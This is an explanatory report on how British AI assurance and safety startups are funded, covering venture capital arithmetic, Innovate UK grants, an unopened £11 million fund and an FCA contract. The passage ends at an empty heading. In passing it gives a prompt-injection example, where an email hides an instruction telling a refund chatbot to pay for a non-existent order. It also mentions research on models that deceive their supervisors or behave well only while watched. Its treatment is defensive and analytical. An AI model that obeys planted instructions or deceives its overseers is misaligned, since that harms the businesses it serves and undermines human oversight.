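# Funding sources of British AI assurance and safety startups

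## The firms and the kinds of money open to them

AI assurance and safety startups test, audit, secure or study artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One might check a lender's credit model for bias, another might block attacks on chatbots, and a third might study how advanced AI could escape human control. Young firms seldom survive on sales alone, and in Britain these startups draw on four main sources of outside money: venture capital funds, which buy shares in young firms and aim to sell them at a profit; civilian public bodies; the defence budget; and philanthropy. Each source has its advocates. Firms with different sources of funding tend to do different work, though people disagree about why.

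The British government calls much of this activity AI assurance, meaning the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. That definition and most of the official figures on the field come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT ran AI policy until the prime minister divided up its functions in July 2026. The Cabinet Office then took over responsibility for AI strategy and for the AI Security Institute, the state body that researches risks from advanced AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

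### Four kinds of work

A compliance product helps a customer show that it meets laws, standards or its own AI policies. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives an example from BSI, the national standards body. BSI's auditors examine a client's algorithms, models and datasets, measure bias by the method in an international standard, and verify that the system performs as intended. Startups sell similar services, often as software. The DRCF, a joint forum of British regulators, notes that this work is also called AI auditing. According to DRCF research reported by DSIT, larger providers tended to audit a system's whole life cycle, while smaller ones tended to sell hands-off reviews of how a client governs its AI.

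An AI security product finds or blocks attacks on a company's AI systems. Suppose a retailer lets a chatbot read customers' emails and issue refunds. A fraudster can hide an instruction in an email that tells the chatbot to refund an order that never existed. The security product scans emails for such instructions before they reach the chatbot and blocks them.

Defence work is testing or research for the armed forces, defence laboratories or security agencies. QinetiQ, a large British contractor, runs testing and evaluation at 16 Ministry of Defence sites. According to *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), that arrangement led to Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teaming with an autonomous one. A smaller firm may reach customers like these through a subcontract, as happened in policing. When police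 forces wanted independent tests of live facial recognition, the National Physical Laboratory got the job and passed work to a private company.

Safety research deals with severe risks from advanced AI, and its main output is knowledge. A typical project might give a model a task on which it would score better by deceiving its supervisors, then record how often and under what conditions it does so. The project produces a paper, and perhaps some test code that anyone can download, but no sales.

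AI security products and assurance both involve testing an AI system, but they have different buyers and test for different things. Both AI security and safety research use red teaming, in which testers attack a system themselves to find its weak points. AI security startups enter an existing market, because corporate security teams already have budgets and buy tools against hackers. DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) put the British cyber security industry at 2,603 firms with £14.7 billion in revenue. A startup that audits hiring software, by contrast, often has to persuade its customers that they need an audit at all. Security testing also doesn't establish that a system is fair, since a bank's chatbot can resist every hidden instruction and still steer women towards worse loans than men.

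DSIT treated AI assurance and AI security separately. In November 2024, the same month it published its assurance study, it commissioned Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* and aligned that work with its annual count of cyber security firms. Counting security tools as safety products will make venture capital funding for safety look generous, and may obscure how little of the money went to research.

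### How large the market is

In a 2024 study, DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it. The study combined a survey of business leaders with an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics.

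Only 84 of the 524 firms are specialised companies with assurance as part of their core offering. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other things, and 33 companies that use AI and assure it in-house. The specialists contributed £0.36 billion, an average of about £4.3 million each, but most are very small, so a few larger ones probably account for much of that total. A government study in 2023 had identified only 17 specialists. DSIT took the difference as evidence of rapid growth, and some of it surely is, but a study devoted to assurance will also find firms that a general survey of the AI sector misses.

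DSIT left out charities, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercial services. The £1.01 billion figure therefore excludes the groups most likely to do safety research with donated money.

Ten months later, in its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government wrote that its 2024 analysis had identified 161 UK-based assurance firms, a much lower number that does not appear in the 2024 study. The minister's foreword to the same roadmap still refers to over 524 companies "operating in the market". The wording suggests that 524 firms sell assurance in Britain, wherever they have their headquarters, and that 161 of them are British. If so, the 84 specialists, which DSIT described as UK-based, make up about half of the British firms. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because the government did not explain how it reached 161 and no combination of the four published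 categories adds up to that number.

The forecasts for 2035 moved in the opposite direction, from £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion, because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* explains that the lower figure assumes the market keeps growing at roughly the rate of the previous five years, even with many of its present obstacles still in place. The minister's foreword in 2024 presented the same figure as a reward for government action, which is not what the economists had calculated. The higher figure assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI, which would leave far more AI to assure. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast needs growth of about 18.5% a year and the higher about 30%, a difference that compounds to a nearly threefold gap over eleven years.

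The £18.8 billion forecast is less certain than its precision suggests. The roadmap's foreword treats the figure as a minimum ("over"), while the ministerial statement made to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), treats it as a maximum ("as much as"). Ministers have since lowered a larger forecast. *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government now expects AI to add £120 billion by 2030, down from the £400 billion estimated in a study Google had commissioned. The assurance forecast also rests on an optimistic view of how quickly businesses will adopt AI, though nothing links it to Google's study.

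The 2024 count is still the latest official one, and Karner and colleagues were still using the £1.01 billion figure in January 2026. The new business department, BIST, continues the government's annual survey of the AI industry, but its *Artificial Intelligence sector study* tracks employment, revenue, value added and investment for the sector as a whole.

The economists thought the market was smaller than it should be. DSIT put the gap between current turnover and possible demand at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, a wide range that reflects how little is known about what customers would pay. Frontier Economics traced the shortfall to four barriers. First, buyers know less than sellers about the quality of what they are buying. A World Privacy Forum review found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. Second, assurance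 has positive externalities, meaning that it benefits people who don't pay for it. If an audit catches a faulty diagnostic system, patients gain, but the hospital's supplier pays for the audit and will buy less auditing than patients would want. Third, the future of the AI market is uncertain, which makes it hard to design a product for it. Fourth, firms fail to coordinate, as when each waits for the others to settle on a standard.

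These barriers affect funders differently. Venture investors routinely take risks on unformed markets, so uncertainty alone need not deter them. Externalities are harder for them, because a benefit that nobody pays for earns no revenue. This is the standard argument for public or charitable money. The UK government accepted part of that argument in its roadmap, where it called market incentives to invest in new assurance methods weak and promised an £11 million innovation fund.

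### Shares, grants, contracts and gifts

Firms receive money in four main forms, and a single source may use several of them. A defence ministry can award a grant or sign a contract, and a philanthropist can buy shares.

A company can raise money by creating new shares and selling them to an investor, such as an investment fund. The money usually arrives in one sum when the sale closes, and the company can spend it on almost anything that serves the business. The fund's partners decide whether to invest largely by how big they think the company could become. The fund then owns part of the company, and it often takes a seat on the board, receives regular accounts and can veto a few major decisions, such as selling the whole company. The company never has to pay the money back, but the fund normally makes a profit only if it later sells its shares for more than it paid.

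Each sale of new shares shrinks the fraction that existing owners hold, an effect known as dilution. In an invented example, a firm's founders own all 1,000,000 of its shares. In a seed round, a startup's first sizeable sale of shares, a fund pays £1 million for 250,000 new ones. The founders then own 80% of the 1,250,000 shares, and the fund owns 20%. Two years later, a second fund pays £5 million for another 312,500 new shares in a Series A, the larger round that usually follows. The founders' million shares are now 64% of the 1,562,500 total, but they are worth more on paper because the price has risen from £4 a share to £16. Two more rounds that each sold a fifth of the company would reduce the founders' holding to 41%, and the other shareholders together could then outvote them.

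A firm gives up no shares in return for a grant, but the money is tied to an agreed project or purpose, so a team that finds a better idea halfway through needs the funder's permission to pursue it. Assessors typically score applications for public grants against published criteria. These grants often cover only part of a project's cost and reimburse the firm after it has spent its own money, so a startup without cash may win a grant but be unable to start the work. The firm must also report its progress, keep records of its spending and sometimes publish the results.

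Under a contract, the firm sells a service specified by a public or private customer and may make a profit. The customer pays on delivery or at agreed milestones. The firm sometimes reports only to that customer, since confidentiality terms can stop it from publishing its findings and the customer may own the results. The wait before signing can hurt a small company more than the contract's terms. Karner and colleagues list slow procurement among the barriers to demand for assurance in defence and security.

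A donor who makes a gift gets no shares or specified service in return. Individual donors and foundation staff sometimes decide within weeks, and the money tends to arrive up front. The recipient may only have to give a short account of how it spent the money. Many foundations call all their payments grants, which is accurate when the money is for an agreed project. The recipient gives up very little on paper, but it comes to depend on the goodwill of a few people who have no obligation to fund it again the next year. Companies find gifts harder to get than charities do, because a charitable foundation has to make sure that its money serves a charitable purpose and does not simply enrich shareholders.

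### Selection and steering

Suppose ten British startups took venture capital and eight of them now sell AI security products. This could be selection, in which the funds picked firms that were already selling security products and turned the others away. It could also be steering, in which some of the eight began with something else, perhaps safety research, and moved to security products because of the investment. The board may have pressed for revenue, or the founders may have known that they would need rising sales to raise the next round. A list of today's firms and their funders would look the same in either case.

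The difference matters to anyone who wants more safety research. If selection explains the pattern, a research team can accept venture capital without much fear for its purpose, but few funds will make an offer, and the remedy is more money from funders who want research. If steering explains it, venture capital is itself a risk to that purpose, so it matters who sits on the board, what the company's founding documents commit it to, and how soon the investors expect to sell.

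Telling steering by investors apart from selection requires each firm's history, including what it did before it was funded and whether its work changed afterwards. It helps to compare firms that took investment with similar firms that did not, since a whole field can shift towards products when customers start asking for them. Even a good history can mislead, because founders who know what investors like may change their plans before the first meeting, and the record then looks the same as selection. Firms that find no money also often close, so the mix of work in the field can change a great deal even if no surviving firm changes what it does.

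## Venture capital and the case that customers will pay for safer AI

Venture capital firms and their co-investors put about £8 billion into British companies in 2025, according to *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026), a report by the industry's trade body, UK Private Capital. The government's innovation fund for AI assurance is worth £11 million. Some people in AI safety want startups in their field to seek venture capital. They have to persuade investors that customers will pay for safer AI, and persuade their colleagues that what customers pay for reduces the risks those colleagues worry about most.

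### One tool for two problems

Marius Hobbhahn gives a detailed version of the argument in *The case for AGI safety products*. He runs Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and published the essay as Apollo became a for-profit company. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean systems that could competently run a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and also earns a profit.

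Suppose a bank uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to write its software. The bank buys a monitor that watches the agents and intervenes when one is about to delete a database or copy customer records. It pays for the monitor because a deleted database would cost it money. Hobbhahn claims that whoever builds a good monitor for the bank also learns how to catch a much more capable model that is working against its developers.

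That claim depends on tools carrying over from today's models to future ones, and from commercial problems to severe risks. Hobbhahn expects the systems that automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of today's, so tools built now should still work on them, or at least adapt faster than new ones could be built. Even if a future model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, he thinks the code it writes and its exchanges with other software will stay readable for longer. Companies already pay to stop models leaking private data and to stop users tricking them into breaking their rules. Hobbhahn accepts that most such problems have little to do with severe risks, but some share a solution. For example, access controls that limit a dishonest employee also limit a model with aims its developers never intended.

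The longer version of *The case for AGI safety products* calls the first assumption "very load-bearing". It says that anyone who thinks AI safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough should reject the argument, because selling monitoring tools to banks won't produce one.

Hobbhahn bases his estimate of the market on computer security, which he puts at about 5% to 10% of the IT market. If AI takes over a growing share of the economy and the people overseeing it spend a similar proportion on keeping it safe, the market would be enormous. At that rate, a company with a £10 million AI budget would spend £500,000 to £1 million on safety. This is more an analogy than a forecast, and Hobbhahn says the true share could be much lower if AI turns out to be easy to control, or much higher if safety is the only thing holding back its use. Some of the spending would also come out of existing security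 budgets.

He has two more reasons for wanting people who care about severe risks to start these companies now. Automated safety research uses a lot of computing power, and he expected that an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on it in 2026 or 2027. He guesses that investors can supply such sums faster than donors. He also thinks the market would take years to appear on its own, and that founders interested only in profit would wait for failures, which is too late if the failure is a catastrophe.

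### Revenue as a test of usefulness

Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes of BlueDot, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, put more weight on feedback. A research group can survive for years by convincing grantmakers and fellow researchers that its work matters, even if nobody uses the results. A company whose product isn't useful finds out sooner, because customers stop paying. Manifund, a non-profit that runs a donation platform, makes the same point in *Don't default to nonprofit*. It says rounds of charitable fundraising are three to twelve months apart, while a business can learn from its sales within days.

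Mawby and Landes also argue that philanthropy is much smaller than venture capital and that fewer funders control it, so a charity can lose its income when one grantmaker changes its mind. They cite an estimate that venture investment in AI was roughly $190 billion in 2025. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) describes an example of this fragility, the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022.

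The size comparison has since become less one-sided. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that commitment at $112 billion at the offer price. The founders have not promised the money to AI safety, and many employees who may also donate cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so for now the money is mostly a prospect. A pledge by seven people also does little to spread control among more funders. Manifund doubts that the number of grantmakers can grow as fast as the money, which would leave applicants waiting for decisions from the same few grantmakers.

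Venture capital is also more concentrated than its total suggests. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda (2020) worried that a relatively small number of investors hold and direct much of the capital behind radical new technology. A startup that one fund rejects can try many others, as Mawby and Landes say, but they may well reject it for the same reason.

In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston rejects the idea that safety slows progress. Ralston is a former president of Y Combinator, the American startup programme, and now runs a fund that invests in AI safety companies. He compares AI with air travel, which billions of people use because decades of work made it safe, and with cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets companies do business online. He expects businesses to adopt AI only as fast as they come to trust it. On this view, a safety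 company gives its customers the confidence to use more AI, which is easier to sell than protection for other people.

All of these advocates except Manifund have a direct commercial interest in whether customers will pay for safer AI. Hobbhahn sells agent monitoring, Ralston invests in safety startups, Mawby is building one, and Landes started a BlueDot programme to incubate them. They may still be right, and Hobbhahn lists his own motivated reasoning among the dangers, but their confidence about demand is weaker evidence than signed orders from customers.

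### How a venture fund makes its return

Even a profitable safety company may be a poor investment for a venture fund because of how funds make money. A fund raises money from investors such as pension schemes and wealthy individuals, who may wait years for a return. UK Private Capital found an average wait of almost seven years for British holdings sold in 2025. Fund managers charge an annual fee and keep a share of the profit, typically 20% to 30%, according to Holloway's *Appendix B*.

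In this example with invented numbers, a fund raises £100 million and aims to return £300 million to its investors. Fees use up £20 million, leaving £80 million to invest, and the managers keep 20% of the profit. To pay its investors £300 million, the fund has to sell its shares for £350 million, since the managers take £50 million of the £250 million profit.

The fund puts £4 million into each of 20 startups and gets 20% of each one. Every startup that survives then raises money three more times, selling a fifth of the company each time, so the fund's stake shrinks to about 10% by the time it sells. The 20 companies must therefore be worth £3.5 billion between them. If they all did equally well, £175 million each would be enough. They won't, because many startups fail and a few do extremely well. One way to reach the target would be:

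| Invented outcome | Companies | Sale price of each | Fund's 10% share in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Modest success | 9 | £100 million | £90 million |
| Large success | 1 | £2.6 billion | £260 million |
| All companies | 20 | | £350 million |

The one large success brings in nearly three times as much as the other 19 companies combined. IMD's *Three key steps for CFOs in the AI era* describes venture funds as looking for this kind of company. Selling a company for £100 million would make most founders rich, but the fund would receive only £10 million, a thirty-fifth of what it needs. Its managers cannot know in advance which startup will succeed on that scale, so they want every company they back to have some chance of doing so.

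The British Business Bank's *UK Venture Capital Financial Returns 2025* (2025) found that only 8% of British funds had reached the target of three times their investors' money, against 13% of American ones. British funds that started between 2002 and 2020 were together worth 1.84 times what their investors had paid in, but had returned only 0.69 times that amount in cash. If the invented fund aimed for 1.84 times instead, it would need to sell its shares for £205 million. With the same nine modest successes, its best company would still have to sell for £1.15 billion.

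### Why the arithmetic favours software

Suppose, again with invented figures, that buyers value a fast-growing software company at ten times its annual sales. To be worth £2.6 billion, the company needs annual sales of £260 million, or 2,600 customers paying £100,000 a year each. It writes its monitor once, so each extra customer adds little cost beyond computing and support. Many customers will renew without much persuasion once their staff rely on the tool.

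An auditing consultancy grows by hiring. Acquirers might pay only twice its annual sales, because its value lies largely in people who can leave. At that price, if each auditor brings in £200,000 a year, the firm would need 6,500 auditors to sell for the same £2.6 billion. That is about half the workforce DSIT counted in the British AI assurance market. One-off audits make growth harder still, since the firm has to find new work when each job ends. A venture fund would turn such a firm down, even though it could be a good business for its owners, with steady profits and no outside shareholders.

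Open research is the hardest safety work to sell, because a company can charge only for something it can withhold from people who don't pay, and anyone can read a published paper. Manifund says that research for publication clearly suits a non-profit, as do watchdogs of AI companies, which shouldn't take money from the companies they watch. Hobbhahn accepts much of this. He thinks that theory and most AI governance work should stay outside for-profit companies, and that some good safety research could make a small profit without ever interesting an investor. For that work, he suggests a non-profit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

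All of this also applies outside AI safety. Lerner and Nanda warned that only a "very narrow band" of innovations meets the requirements of institutional venture investors. Monitors and automated red teaming meet those requirements more easily than audits do, regardless of which benefits the public more.

### Objections to for-profit safety work

Mawby and Landes acknowledge that markets underprice safety because of the externalities that Frontier Economics found in the assurance market, but they argue that a product has to exist before a government can sensibly require companies to use it. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* adds that lawsuits, fines and scandals can turn harm to others into a cost for the company. It cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which produced an estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. After California's attorney general opened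 an investigation, xAI introduced technical measures and limited image generation to paying subscribers.

That episode supports only part of the argument. Legal pressure led xAI to change its own product, but the post mentions no purchase from a safety startup. A firm under investigation may also look for the cheapest change that satisfies the regulator. Lawsuits also need a victim who can sue, so they are a poor guide to harms too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, including loss of control over misaligned systems, and that these require public investment and international cooperation.

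Kat Woods, who gives career advice on AI safety, argues in *should you start a for profit ai safety org* that customers want their own lives to get better immediately and usually don't care whether a purchase improves the world. She says donors distort a charity's work too, but only towards their own view of what would help. A company's extra money and speed are no use if its customers steer it badly, she argues, because "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter." She would try a non-profit first and consider a company if the handful of possible donors had all said no.

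Mawby and Landes would answer that researchers also go in the wrong direction, chasing prestigious publications and pleasing grantmakers, and that nobody stops them. This is a fair criticism of grants, but it doesn't show that customers guide research any better. The bank in the earlier example will notice if its monitor misses a deleted database, but probably not if it misses a model that behaves well only while being watched, since nothing has yet gone wrong. Revenue is therefore good evidence that a monitor catches the first kind of failure but almost no evidence that it catches the second, so the case for relying on customers depends on Hobbhahn's claim that skill at one transfers to the other.

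A commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* worried instead that "safety monitors" might just make AI more reliable for business, so that companies would use more of it and developers would earn more from building stronger models. Apollo's side agreed that good monitors would make commercial AI more useful, but thought them unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people already work on that full-time. Sales figures can't settle whether the extra use is a benefit. Ralston would say it is, but people who think AI's unreliability usefully slows it down would disagree.

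### Getting "pulled sideways"

Hobbhahn himself warns that founders can start with good intentions and get "pulled sideways" by profit. He gives three examples. One company sells safety evaluations to AI developers, who will pay more for tests of raw ability and simulated tasks for training stronger models. Another builds safety monitors, finds that customers will pay more to use them to analyse what their models can do, and moves staff to that work. A third starts by selling to AI developers, discovers that there are too few of them, and ends up selling ordinary businesses tools that have no clear connection to future risks.

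The third example follows almost directly from the fund arithmetic. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a startup that has promised its investors a chance at a £2.6 billion sale can't reach it with so few customers unless each pays an enormous amount. The startup will also have a respectable excuse for each step away from work on severe risks. More revenue could pay for more safety research later, and building ordinary monitors could teach the team to build better ones for severe risks. Hobbhahn thinks such arguments are sometimes true, but that it is very hard to tell when.

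His remedy is founders who care about the mission, which is weak protection if investors can outvote them. Mawby and Landes are less worried and think that drifting from a mission can be healthy when the mission was a bad idea. That holds for a research group working on a problem nobody has, but not for one whose problem was real but had no paying customers.

Critics of for-profit safety work often cite OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* reports that by 2024 OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and that roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. OpenAI earns its money from powerful models, so its history is weak evidence about startups that sell monitoring tools. But it does suggest that a company can drift from its founding purpose when it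 stands to make enough money by doing so.

### What would have to be true of customers

The case holds only if many businesses lose money when their AI fails, or expect a court or regulator to make them pay for harm to others. They would also have to buy protection from an independent company rather than build it themselves or accept whatever the AI developer includes for free. They would need to be able to tell good products from bad ones, which Frontier Economics thought assurance buyers often could not do. And enough of them would have to keep buying for the market to produce the occasional billion-pound company.

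Customers could buy these products and make investors rich without reducing severe risks. The case for safety also depends on customers continuing, as models improve, to demand protection against failures that resemble the dangerous ones. A bank that wants to know why an agent hid a mistake is paying for something close to safety research, but if it only wants fewer mistakes, the monitor's maker will learn only how to reduce them. Hobbhahn considers agent monitoring the most obvious product to meet both the commercial and safety requirements, though he wrote that this had "not yet been verified in practice".

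## Innovate UK and other public money for assurance products

DSIT's argument for spending public money on AI assurance starts from the problem that customers can't easily judge what they are buying, which Frontier Economics also identified as a barrier. Some auditors hold certificates, but the UK government wrote in its 2025 roadmap that the quality of these certificates was hard to establish and that none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Buyers who can't recognise careful work won't pay extra for it, so the firms doing it gain little.

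Small suppliers may need to see a system's training data or inner workings to audit it, but customers often refuse because they fear exposing trade secrets. The work also requires people who know machine learning, law and technical standards, and firms mostly train their own because practical courses are scarce and expensive. Startups see little of how AI developers build their newest models, so it is hard to design tests for those models. DSIT concluded that developing new testing methods required funding the market wouldn't supply and somewhere for developers and assurance firms to work together.

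Grants for new tools don't help buyers judge the tools already on sale. The government is trying to solve that problem by building a profession. In June 2026 it launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. DSIT had also considered schemes to certify testing processes or accredit whole firms, but thought the market too young for either. Certification can also be hard on startups. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average. A code of ethics may eventually bring assurance firms more customers, but it doesn't fund their research, and most have gone to Innovate UK for that.

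### How an Innovate UK grant works

Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, awards most of DSIT's research and development grants to businesses, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It runs themed competitions, each with its own budget, deadline and rules. In March 2025, applicants waited an average of about 46 days for a decision, down from more than 62.

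In Innovate UK's *AI solutions to develop AI competencies in key sectors* competition, for example, applicants could request £50,000 to £100,000 for a project lasting six to ten months. Work had to start on the first day of a month, after Innovate UK had approved the grant offer letter. A startup waiting for approval therefore can't put its engineers on the project, and has to find them other work or pay them from its own funds.

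The grant covers part of a project's eligible costs, such as staff salaries, but generally not the cost of finding customers for the finished product. Innovate UK usually pays up to 70% of a small firm's costs for research and up to 45% for development closer to the market, with lower limits for bigger companies. The limits exist because a grant is a subsidy, which could give the company an unfair advantage over competitors. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 lets public bodies give smaller sums with fewer checks, up to £315,000 per company over three financial years.

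nquiringminds, a British security company, received the full 70%. Its project, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, develops a standard way to list what went into an AI system, including its training data, and to attach precise claims about how far each part can be trusted. UKRI's *TAIBOM*, the official record, lists costs of £1,057,520 for the company and a grant of £740,263. nquiringminds had to find the other £317,257 itself.

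Innovate UK normally pays in arrears, every three months. Suppose a startup wins a 70% grant for a one-year project costing £400,000. It spends £100,000 in the first quarter and claims back £70,000, but by the time that money arrives it is already spending the second £100,000. It therefore needs well over £100,000 in the bank, and it must cover the remaining £120,000 of the project itself. For many startups, this means public grants supplement venture capital rather than replace it.

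### Assurance firms among the winners

The largest relevant competition was Innovate UK's *Accelerating trustworthy AI*, worth up to £21 million. Innovate UK set aside £2 million for feasibility studies and gave most of the rest to bigger projects in a second phase. The competition's stated aim was to speed up the adoption of trusted AI by removing bottlenecks in development and deployment. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* lists the 21 projects that won second-phase grants in February 2024, which averaged about £900,000 each. The winners also got training and expert advice through BridgeAI, an Innovate UK programme that helps businesses adopt AI.

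Most of them were not assurance firms. One was building an AI assistant for interior designers that could explain its suggestions, another wanted its customer service chatbot to make up fewer answers, and a third recommended ways to save energy. These companies were trying to make their own products more trustworthy, which is useful but doesn't give anyone else a way to check an AI system. Judging by the project titles, six of the 21 clearly were building tools for that purpose:

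| Firm | Project | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| Aival | Software for radiology staff to check commercial AI products at their own hospital | Hospitals |
| Etiq AI | Software for trustworthy AI | Companies building AI |
| Holistic AI | Risk management platform for creating insurance products | Insurers |
| Newton's Tree | Service for monitoring AI across several sites | Hospitals |
| nquiringminds | Trusted AI Bill of Materials | Companies building or buying AI |
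| RAIQC | Tools for evaluating medical imaging AI before and after it goes on sale | Makers and users of medical AI |

Wyser's research into bias in speech recognition could count as a seventh. If the other six received average grants, assurance firms got around £5.4 million of the £19 million. On this rough estimate, counting the whole £19 million as support for assurance would overstate it more than threefold.

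Holistic AI first won a grant to study whether a risk management platform for insurers was feasible, then built one in the second phase. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Building trust in AI* (2026) values that phase at about £1.12 million, which may be the full cost of the project rather than the grant. The UK government's *Holistic AI* describes the company's main product as a dashboard on which a business lists the AI systems it uses, tracks their risks and checks them against the law. The company used the grant money to take this general compliance product into insurance, a regulated industry.

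DSIT ran its own smaller competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded over £500,000 to four teams for new ways to audit AI systems for bias. The teams worked on healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education, and DSIT encouraged them to collaborate with regulators. The challenge ended in March 2025, and the teams made their solutions public. The grants averaged about £125,000, which can pay for a prototype but not for the years of selling it afterwards.

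Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems, won an Innovate UK grant. Carruthers (2023), in *Grant to 'Determine Real World AI Trustworthiness and Robustness'*, announced that Advai would build artificial test environments for computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. Engineers could then see how a system failed without anyone getting hurt in a real deployment. Advai also planned measures to predict failures from unbalanced training data, deliberate attacks, or bias by race or gender. It did not say how much the grant was worth. Later that year Advai (2023) announced a Knowledge Transfer Partnership, a type of project that Innovate UK part-funds to bring outside expertise into a business. The partnership would build an automated service to turn a customer's broad requirements into tests and evidence.

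AI security firms can also start in CyberASAP, a government-funded programme that helps university researchers turn cyber security ideas into companies. It supports researchers who may not yet have a company for investors to buy shares in. Participants test whether anyone would buy the idea, then build a prototype and show it to investors. Mindgard, an AI security firm from Lancaster University, went through the programme before it raised venture capital.

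### The £11 million fund

In September 2025 ministers promised the assurance industry an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* said applications were due to open in the spring. A ministerial statement to Parliament added that the fund would focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy.

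On 21 January 2026, DSIT signed a £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the public measurement institute that had tested facial recognition for the police. According to the official contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), NPL will run the new centre until March 2030. DSIT held no competition, on the grounds that technical reasons left no reasonable alternative supplier.

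NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund and said it would deliver the fund's objectives. *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) also describes it as part of the fund. If the whole contract counts against the £11 million, only £500,000 remains for anything else. VAT would take the contract to £12.6 million, more than the fund itself, though government departments can reclaim VAT on some services.

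The fund's promised call for applications seems not to have opened by November 2026. In February, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing for startups in AI safety and governance. In March, the minister named the NPL centre, the Sovereign AI Unit and a scheme for trying out AI products under supervision, but no grants from the fund (Parallel Parliament, *New Businesses*, 2026). OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July but described its spending as still to come. Before a September meeting on the roadmap's first year, techUK's *One year on* proposed discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

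The call NPL opened in September was for evidence. It asked firms, regulators and AI users what they couldn't yet test, what stood in the way and where public support would help. Crick said the answers would help the centre decide which testing problems to take on first. The call closed on 9 October. A month later, NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* invited guests to learn about "future funding and support opportunities". There is no public sign that any startup had received a grant from the fund by then.

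NPL could still pass some of its money on. Under the contract, it is to help industry develop and check new assurance products, and the AI minister said the centre would bring startups together with industry and researchers (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). But DSIT set no target for grants to firms. Each year, NPL must produce at least three research outputs and hold at least three events. It must also complete at least three collaborative research projects or industry events in total, a target it could meet with events alone. Access to NPL's scientists could be valuable to a startup, but the startup would still need money for salaries.

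DSIT can reasonably defend choosing measurement work over grants. If the main problem is that buyers can't compare assurance products, a shared and trusted way of measuring AI systems could help every honest supplier, whereas a grant helps only the firm that receives it. No startup would pay to develop such methods and then let its competitors use them. But this is a different policy from the one DSIT announced, and the firms that planned for a spring competition had to find their money elsewhere.

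### One contract, 141 bids

Public bodies can also support assurance firms by buying from them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services, wanted specialist help with AI Live Testing, a service for financial firms preparing to use AI with real customers. The supplier would help the FCA explore how to test these systems, from their input data to the outcomes for customers.

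Advai won the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) contract to support AI live testing, worth £280,560 before VAT. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025) records 141 tenders, seven of which the regulator assessed in the final stage. Small and medium-sized firms submitted six of the seven, so their size was apparently not a major disadvantage. The contract was due to run for nine months from September 2025, with an option to extend it by three months.

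The contract was worth about £1,990 per bidder. A few days of a specialist's time would cost more than that, and if the average tender did too, the bidders together spent more on competing for the work than the FCA paid for it. The notice gives only the number of tenders, so some may have been hasty or had little chance of winning. Even so, the competition suggests that many firms wanted to sell assurance to a public body and very few such contracts were on offer.

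Advai's fee came to about £31,000 a month, enough to fund a small team but not to transform a company. The association with the regulator may be worth more. Advai told prospective customers that it would help shape best practice for using AI safely in finance, and one of its founders spoke at NPL's launch a year later. A bank choosing a testing firm may well find that reassuring. But Advai already had defence customers when it won the contract, so its success is little evidence of how a firm without public work gets its first public contract.

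The FCA is funded by fees from the firms it regulates, not by taxpayers, so the financial industry in effect paid for this assurance itself. That suggests one way around the externality problem Frontier Economics described, because a regulator can charge a whole industry for testing that no single bank would fund.

### What Sovereign AI offers

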